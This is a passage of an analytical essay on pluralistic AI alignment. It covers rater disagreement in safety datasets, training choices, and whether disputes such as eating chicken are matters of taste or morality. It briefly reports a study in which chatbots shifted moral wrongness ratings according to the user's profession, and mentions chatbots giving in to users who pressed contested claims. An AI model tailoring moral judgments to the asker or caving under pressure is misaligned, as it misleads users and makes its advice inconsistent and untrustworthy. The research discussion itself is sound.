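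The result shows that people's differences are partly stable, but stable differences can be moral as well as matters of taste. A villager may consistently prefer noodles and oppose cockfights. Personalising judgments of harm is also riskier than personalising response length. If a safety filter adapts to a user who sees little harm in fraud, that user gets help with fraud and somebody else loses money.

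*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies the line between hateful and merely offensive speech using HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed about nearly half the posts. In the test set, 42.6 percent of the disputed posts had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels, so all the raters thought the post was bad but disagreed about whether it was hateful. This is a large share, but about a third would be unremarkable, since three labels can conflict in only three pairs.

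Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers, one on the majority's labels, one on the proportions of raters who chose each label, and one on each rater's labels separately. The first two were right about 80 percent of the time on posts with unanimous labels and 58 percent on disputed ones. The third did slightly better on unanimous posts and worse on disputed ones, but it was less confident when it made mistakes at the boundary.

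"Right" here means matching the majority. On a post with two votes against one, a rater picked at random matches the majority only two thirds of the time, so 58 percent isn't as far below human performance as it sounds. A more serious problem is that the first classifier averaged 71 percent confidence when it was wrong at the boundary, so a moderator who relied on it would have little warning that people disagreed about the post.

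The raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When one rater chose "hateful" and another "offensive", their highlighted words overlapped by more than half in 58 percent of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same things but set different thresholds for hatred. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to rule out noise.

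The disagreement isn't a matter of taste just because people use different thresholds. Two people may differ only over how to use the word "hateful", much as they might over how few hairs make a man bald. But if a website removes hateful posts and keeps offensive ones, the threshold determines which attacks people have to put up with, and the people attacked may reasonably object to where it is set.

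### Five ways of handling disagreement

A developer still has to choose how to use the ratings, and that choice has a measurable effect. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers that a chatbot without safety filters gave to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer for toxicity on a five-point scale. Averaged across toxicity and four other qualities, raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers.

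Ali and colleagues used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models, using five ways of handling disagreement. Another AI system then scored the trained models' answers. A more negative number means that training reduced toxicity more.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
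| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than using the majority's rating. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly because so few answers had them. But the amount of data probably doesn't explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both give one rating per answer. Averaging may have done better because it preserves some of the minority's concern. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2. Ali and colleagues also found that five-point ratings worked better than yes-or-no ratings, which fits this explanation.

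The experiment is good evidence against throwing away minority ratings, but Ali and colleagues don't treat toxicity as a matter of taste. Each of the five methods produces one model for everybody, and they judge the methods by how much they reduce toxicity. The third person's rating of 5 helps the way an extra doctor's opinion helps with a diagnosis. If toxicity ratings only expressed taste, there would be no reason to consider the least toxic model the best.

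Men in the study rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. The difference in ratings may be more than a matter of taste, because many of the prompts came from tests for bias and harmful behaviour, and a man who tolerates an insulting answer about women is not the one being insulted. A developer who treated the difference as taste might give men and women different chatbots.

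### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some disagreements in the data may concern neither taste nor morality. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), people often give ratings when they have no real opinion or have made one up on the spot. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

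Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these. In 14, the person seemed to have constructed a preference from whatever came to mind. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

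They also found that when people in Li and colleagues' data rated two wordings of the same request for harm, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17 percent of cases. One participant rated two similar requests about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

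The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the overall verdict too permissive. They may be right, but consistency is easier for people who give extreme ratings, since someone can be perfectly consistent by rating every prompt 100 without thinking about any of them.

Checking for consistency is still worthwhile, because no scheme should accommodate a preference that nobody has, but it can't separate taste from morality. Ghafouri and colleagues define a genuine preference as a real attitude that reflects a person's "values or tastes", and both moral values and tastes can pass their tests. A villager who has always loved noodles and hated cockfighting will give consistent answers about both.

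### Moral ratings that change with the user

Besides people's ratings, we can look for the line between taste and morality in the behaviour of finished chatbots, which may already adapt their moral judgements to the user. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested this in 12,000 conversations with two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

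In each conversation, the user first sent four messages that conveyed one of twenty professions, such as judge, teacher, debt collector or casino pit boss. The messages contained ordinary professional reasoning and no moral opinions. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong an act was from 0 to 100. The ten acts were based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of common moral rules, which includes rules against killing, deceiving, cheating and breaking the law. Fourie and colleagues repeated every combination 30 times with each model.

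The user's profession affected the ratings of all ten acts in both models. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36.2 points between professions, and its average for depriving someone of pleasure varied by 36.8. Gemini's largest range was 21.7 points, for breaking the law. Community organisers got much more lenient ratings of lawbreaking than debt collectors and repossession agents did. Gemini's ratings of killing varied much less, partly because their average of 99.5 left little room for variation.

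At first sight, the models treat morality as a matter of taste. They seem to recommend different moral views to different users, as a good waiter recommends different dishes to different customers. These users hadn't expressed a view for the models to agree with, unlike those in the study by Vishwarupe and colleagues, who pressed a contested claim until the chatbot gave in.

A more charitable explanation is that the models interpreted the act differently depending on who asked. "Breaking the law" might suggest a peaceful sit-in when a community organiser asks and theft when a casino pit boss does. Someone who thinks theft is worse than a sit-in could then give different ratings without thinking that morality depends on who is asking. Sousa and colleagues raised the same possibility about people who seemed to become relativists when one of the judges came from the Amazon. Fourie and colleagues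 could test this explanation by describing the act in more detail, as Sousa and colleagues did. If a model still rated the same sit-in 30 points worse when a debt collector asked, this explanation would fail.

The models tended to guess a profession when none was given, so Fourie and colleagues had no ratings for a user without one and can't tell which ratings the professions distorted. The two models are also small and old by current standards. Still, the practical worry is that a model might give a gamecock breeder and a vet different answers about whether the same cockfight is wrong. Fourie and colleagues suggest that how much moral ratings may acceptably vary with the user should depend partly on people's social roles. That makes sense when a role changes someone's duties, as a doctor's does, but much less sense for a breeder, whose role mainly gives him a reason to want a particular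 answer.

### What a split leaves out

Researchers often measure disagreement by its variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*) when a share *p* of raters says yes. For the village's votes on dinner, mourning clothes and cockfights, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 each time. A model could predict all three splits perfectly and still have no information about whether each was a matter of taste.

The difficulty remains when the raters are experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) describes experts' disagreement about the safety of AI in mental health as "framework-based and normative". Clinicians may split as evenly over the safety of a chatbot's reply as other people would over its length, but a patient could be harmed if the developer treated the clinicians' disagreement as a difference in style.

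A developer could train a model to recognise the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues listed, since the model can read the prompts and answers as well as the votes. It might learn to tell a dispute about an answer's length from one about disciplining pets. But somebody would have to label the examples, and the model would learn that person's view of which disputes are about taste.

Raters could also provide more information than a simple choice does. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not instead of choosing a winner. For 79 percent of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. Chua and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose can create the appearance of a single winner. For example, the year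 Malaysia became independent can acceptably be given as 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers. If they had accepted that share at random, a majority would have accepted more than one answer for about 80 percent of the prompts, so the 79 percent is less remarkable than it looks. The useful finding is that people accept so many answers when they don't have to choose between them.

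This kind of question comes closer to the definition of a matter of taste, which requires that nobody is entitled to demand that others share their attitude. Two villagers who prefer different restaurants would probably each accept the other's choice, while an opponent of cockfighting wouldn't accept an answer that defended it. But many of the sixty who want black at the ceremony would also mark white as unacceptable. Their ratings would show that they demand agreement from the forty, and the association would still have to decide whether they are entitled to demand it.

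## What should a scheme do when people dispute whether something is a matter of taste?

People who eat meat often call it a personal choice. Many vegetarians call it a wrong done to animals and think everyone should stop. The two sides disagree about whether to eat meat, and also about whether that is a matter of taste.

Suppose the village grill serves mostly chicken, and forty of the association's hundred members come to believe it is wrong to kill chickens for food. They ask the association to stop paying for chicken at the monthly dinners. The other sixty answer that this is a matter of taste, since everyone can order what they like. But as with the cockfights, the sixty already wanted to leave the choice to each member, so if the association agrees that the dispute is a matter of taste, it takes their side without considering whether the forty are right.

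Calling the question moral wouldn't give the forty a similar victory, because the association would still have to consider whether killing chickens is wrong, and it might conclude that it isn't. But the sixty would lose something, since their dinner would now depend on an argument they think nobody should have started.

The sixty might say that leaving the choice to each member is neutral, because it doesn't presuppose the contested claim that chickens matter morally. Robinson considers a principle of this kind, which forbids anyone handling a moral disagreement to presuppose a contested moral claim. But people can also disagree about how to handle the disagreement, and if that is a moral question too, nobody can satisfy the principle. Leaving the choice to each member presupposes that the association may let its members choose chicken, which the forty deny.

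### How issues cross the line

A matter of taste can become a moral issue over time. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) use the term *moralisation* for the process by which a preference becomes a value. Their clearest example is smoking in the United States. *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, from Psychology in Action, describes how Americans in the 1950s thought smoking stylish, and film stars and doctors endorsed it. By the 1990s, many people considered it disgusting, inconsiderate and wrong. The argument that smoke harms bystanders contributed to this change by giving non-smokers grounds for complaint. Issues can also lose moral importance, and Rozin and colleagues mention divorce and marijuana as things Americans were ceasing to moralise.

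Whether people treat something as a matter of taste or a moral issue has practical consequences. According to Rozin's later article *The Process of Moralization* (1999), when people moralise something, governments are more likely to take an interest in it and people feel freer to condemn it.

In 1987 Rozin and colleagues surveyed 103 people who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it. Thirty-six had first given it up for moral or ecological reasons and 26 for their health. The moral group rejected a wider range of animal foods, scoring 23.8 out of 27 against 19.9, and felt more disgust at meat. But they didn't dislike its taste, smell, texture and appearance significantly more than the health group did. The participants were volunteers from around one university, so the figures may not hold for vegetarians in general. A scheme that recorded only what people ordered would get much the same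 data from both groups, even though moral vegetarians, unlike most health vegetarians, think people *ought* to avoid meat.

Rozin and colleagues thought meat was at an early stage of moralisation. In *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019) tried to observe the process by following University of Toronto students through a psychology course whose professor often discussed animal suffering. They asked the students up to three times how far they saw eating meat as a moral issue, and sorted 135 of them by how their answers changed. Forty-eight came to see it as more of a moral issue, 40 had high scores throughout, and 47 hardly changed.

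Students moralised meat more if thinking about it made them feel guilt, disgust or similar emotions, or if they connected it with moral principles they already held. They moralised it less if they found meat tasty. The study had no comparison class, and Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have told the professor what he wanted to hear. But any scheme that relies on people's own classifications has a problem if their view of whether meat is a matter of taste depends partly on how good it tastes.

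Eating meat may also influence what people believe about animals. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment and confirmed that when people learn an animal will become food, they think it has less mental capacity. The effect was fairly small, at 0.30 standard deviations, but it changes the belief that ought to help settle the dispute.

People can moralise an activity for good reasons or bad ones. Evidence about passive smoking is a good reason to think differently about smoking. Rozin and colleagues suggest that people also moralise an activity more readily when a stigmatised minority practises it, which is a bad reason. An association that simply followed the trend would sometimes follow new evidence and sometimes prejudice. A fixed list of matters of taste would do no better, since one written in 1955 would probably have included smoking at dinner.

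### Three solutions and moral risk

Robinson's three kinds of solution would treat the chicken differently. A moral solution applies a theory or principle. A utilitarian who counts animals' welfare would probably take chicken off the menu, and one who counts only people's would probably keep it. Since people disagree about which theory is true, Robinson prefers moral solutions that look for principles everybody accepts, such as human rights. But these can't settle a dispute when no shared principle covers it, and human rights don't cover chickens. A compromise solution might serve chicken at three dinners in five. An epistemic solution would treat the members' opinions as evidence about whether eating chicken is wrong.

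Suppose Emma and Fred disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity, and an AI system following the epistemic solution assigns a 50 percent chance that they must. If wrongly keeping the money would be very bad, and giving up a holiday unnecessarily only slightly bad, the system might advise them to donate to be safe.

Robinson thinks that clashes of preference call for compromise and factual disagreements call for evidence, while it is unclear what moral disagreements call for. The villagers can't use this to choose a solution, because they disagree about whether theirs is a clash of preference. Robinson also assumes, for simplicity, that we already know whom a decision affects and that everyone affected gets equal weight, but those two points are most of what people disagree about in a dispute about chicken.

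Robinson argues that the choice between solutions should depend on *moral risk*, meaning the chance of getting things wrong morally and what one would lose by it. Epistemic solutions may be less safe than they look, even though they hedge between moral views, because people who disagree about morality often don't agree on what counts as evidence, as people who disagree about whether a cinema is open do. The risk also depends on the quality of the information. A compromise based on what people buy on Amazon could be a much riskier guide to healthcare policy than the opinions of moral philosophers, but a compromise based on better information might be less risky. Robinson therefore doesn't recommend one kind of solution for every case.

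### A threshold for setting an issue aside

The idea of moral risk can also be applied to the classification itself. The following rule is only an illustration. Let *q* be the chance that an issue is moral, *M* the loss from wrongly setting it aside, and *T* the loss from wrongly moralising it. Setting the issue aside is a mistake with probability *q*, so its expected loss is *qM*. Moralising it is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*T*. The scheme should set the issue aside only when *qM* is less than (1 − *q*)*T*, which means when

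*q* < *T*/(*T* + *M*).

If *M* is nine times *T*, the threshold is 0.1. Suppose an association thinks it is nine times worse to dismiss a moral question about eating chicken as a matter of taste than to treat a matter of taste as a moral question. The association should set the question aside only if the chance that it is moral is below 10 percent. Members who were 80 percent sure that eating chicken was a matter of taste would still have to consider the vegetarians' argument.

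The rule is less impartial than it looks, because somebody has to estimate *M*. A member who thinks chickens barely feel anything might put it at half of *T*, for a threshold of 67 percent. Another, who thinks each bird's death is a serious wrong, might put it at 99 times *T*, for a threshold of 1 percent. Even if both agree that *q* is 20 percent, the first will set the issue aside and the second won't. Estimating *M* requires a view about how much a chicken counts, which is what the two members disagreed about in the first place. The experiment by Jacobs and colleagues suggests that people who expect to eat the chicken will tend to underestimate *M*. Vegetarians may have their own reasons to overestimate it.

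The rule also assumes that the association will correctly answer any moral question it takes up. If it does so only a fraction *r* of the time, taking up a moral question saves only *rM* on average, and the threshold becomes *T*/(*T* + *rM*). With *M* nine times *T* and *r* at one third, the threshold rises from 10 to 25 percent, so an association that judges badly has less reason to treat a disputed question as moral.

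*T* depends on which policy the association is considering. Members would lose fairly little if it took chicken off the menu at twelve dinners a year. They would lose far more if it banned chicken from their homes, though that would also spare more birds. The association therefore needs a separate calculation for each policy, and may find that a single label for the whole subject is too crude.

Extreme claims are another problem. If a villager says that white clothes at the ceremony condemn the dead to eternal torment, *M* might be a million times *T*, and the association could set the matter aside only if the chance that the claim is true were below about one in a million. Anyone could force a debate by claiming stakes this high. The association could cap *M*, but it would need a reason for choosing that cap.

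### What people consider a good compromise

The threshold rule compares expected losses by size alone, so one enormous loss can dominate it. Adding up gains and losses is also the usual way to combine what different groups want. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people think adding gives good compromises. They compared the *Utilitarian Sum*, which adds the groups' benefits, with the *Nash Product*, which multiplies them. The product is small if any group gets very little.

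Participants imagined that a health department wanted their opinion on three proposals affecting three groups. In one scenario, with groups of equal size, one proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and by $101 for each of the others. Another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first of these has the larger sum of savings across the groups, 203 to 153, and the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life.

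The experiment had four versions, each with 102 American participants. Depending on the version, they saw one kind of chart, another kind, both or neither. When the Nash and utilitarian methods recommended different proposals, people who saw a bar chart chose the Nash option in 165 of 216 answers and the utilitarian one in 26, even though the chart showed each proposal's total as an area, which should have helped the utilitarian option. People who saw only numbers chose the Nash option in 116 answers and the utilitarian one in 37, but they found the numbers hard to use. When both methods recommended the same proposal, people chose it in 56 of 132 answers without a chart, compared with 97 of 132 with the bar chart.

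Participants also preferred the Nash Product to a rule that considers only the worst-off group, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality. GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, also favoured the product over the sum, but it was less reliable than people in the simpler scenarios where both methods agreed.

The experiment is good evidence that people dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing. Participants were asked for the "best compromise", which may have encouraged this, and people might answer differently if asked which proposal was right. In the scenarios, everyone's health also plainly mattered. Applying the product to the association's dinners shows how much the result depends on that. In this invented example, each group's outcome has a score from 1 to 10 and the groups have equal weight.

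| Policy | Meat-eaters | Vegetarians | Chickens | Product without chickens | Product with chickens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken at every dinner | 9 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Chicken at every other dinner | 6 | 6 | 5 | 36 | 180 |
| No chicken | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 243 |

If only people count, the best compromise is to serve chicken at every other dinner. If the chickens count as a third group, the best compromise is to serve no chicken. The Nash Product can't determine which groups to include, so someone has to decide that before using it to find a compromise.

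Moore and colleagues suggest that their methods could also help explain how a person who craves a burger but worries about animal welfare decides what to eat. The methods might predict what the person orders, but they would weigh appetite against conscience as two interests to balance. A committed vegetarian would say that appetite shouldn't count against the animal's life at all.

### Voting on the classification

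If the association let its members vote on whether chicken is a matter of taste, the sixty could vote for the classification that suits them, as with the cockfights. An ordinary vote can also produce a contradiction, even when everyone votes sincerely.

Suppose 99 members consider two premises, that farming makes chickens suffer badly and that if it does, eating them is a moral question. A third of the members accept both premises and conclude that eating chicken is a moral question. Another third accept only the first premise, and the rest accept only the second, so neither of these groups accepts the conclusion. Each premise would then pass with two thirds of the vote, but the conclusion would get only one third. Whoever decides whether members vote on the premises or on the conclusion therefore decides the result.

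In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) set out how large a majority would prevent this. They discuss how to combine conflicting perspectives on what is true, including different moral theories, but their mathematics comes from the study of group judgements. Let *k* be the size of the largest set of statements that can't all be true together but could be if any one were removed. Here *k* is 3, for the two premises and the denial of the conclusion. If the association accepts only statements that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept, here more than two thirds, it can never contradict itself. This is because any three majorities of that size share at least one member, and that member's own views are consistent.

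But the association may then reach no verdict. In the example, exactly two thirds accept each premise, so neither passes. Even with larger majorities, the association could endorse the premises without endorsing their conclusion, because if 80 of 100 members accept each premise, as few as 60 may accept both. Requiring unanimity prevents this but leaves every disputed statement undecided.

A supermajority rule therefore needs a default. If eating chicken is a matter of taste unless more than two thirds call it moral, the sixty can keep eating it. If it is moral unless more than two thirds call it taste, the forty can keep it on the agenda, but the villagers who object to white clothes can also keep funeral clothes on the agenda. Someone could defend the second default on the grounds that abandoning a victim is worse than spending an evening debating clothes. This assumes that *M* is larger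 than *T*, and the people who lose under this default might disagree.

A scheme could also let anyone affected by a practice object to leaving it to individuals. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) see principled reasons to let some people block or shape the decisions of a shared AI system. A doctor might do so because of their professional role, and a group's representative because the group chose them. A right to object would protect people in the minority, but chickens can't object or choose a representative. If any member may object for them, one vegetarian can force the association to take up the matter. If the association appoints their representative by majority vote, the sixty can pick someone who supports the grill.

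Before appointing anyone, the association also has to decide whether chickens are entitled to a representative, and whether the dead are entitled to one in the dispute over white clothes. It would still have to decide about the chickens even if it dismissed the vegetarians' complaint as an external preference.

### Where the regress stops

Each procedure answers one moral question by relying on an answer to another. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this is true of social aggregation in general. Somebody has to choose who takes part, how to measure and weigh their views, and which procedure to use, even when AI researchers hope to avoid moral philosophy by building systems that reflect what people collectively want. They say aggregation "merely relocates" the need for moral judgement, often to a place where it is harder to see.

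They give the example of an AI system deciding whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War. The system first has to select the morally relevant facts, so it ignores the hour of posting and considers that the photograph shows a naked child, is in the public domain and is historically important. In one version, one of these considerations favours removing the post and two favour keeping it. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, the system may keep the post but not remove it. If any consideration against an option rules it out, the system may neither keep nor remove the post. The choice of rule matters a great deal, but the system separates what matters morally from what doesn't before applying either rule.

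Adding another level of procedure doesn't help, because people can dispute that level too. In Robinson's example, people disagree about whether to require seatbelts, because some want to prevent deaths and others think the rule would violate freedom. An AI system might be unsure who is right but sure that it should compromise. If people dispute that, the system could treat their views about methods as evidence, conclude that a compromise is best, and settle on a small fine for not wearing a seatbelt. But it would then be assuming that treating views as evidence is the right way to handle the second dispute, which people could also dispute. Robinson concludes that the system has to start from some assumption, and that its designers will have to make some of the important choices without complete agreement or certainty.

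Some starting points are still better than others. People who disagree about chicken might agree that those who want to eat an animal shouldn't be the only judges of whether it can suffer, and the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues gives them a reason to agree. They might also agree to reconsider a classification when someone presents new evidence of harm, as happened with passive smoking. Baum and Slavkovik want AI systems to state their moral assumptions and leave them open to challenge and revision. For example, if the association used the threshold rule, it could publish its estimates of *q*, *M* and *T* with the reasons for each. A member who thought the association had undervalued the chickens would then know which estimate to dispute.
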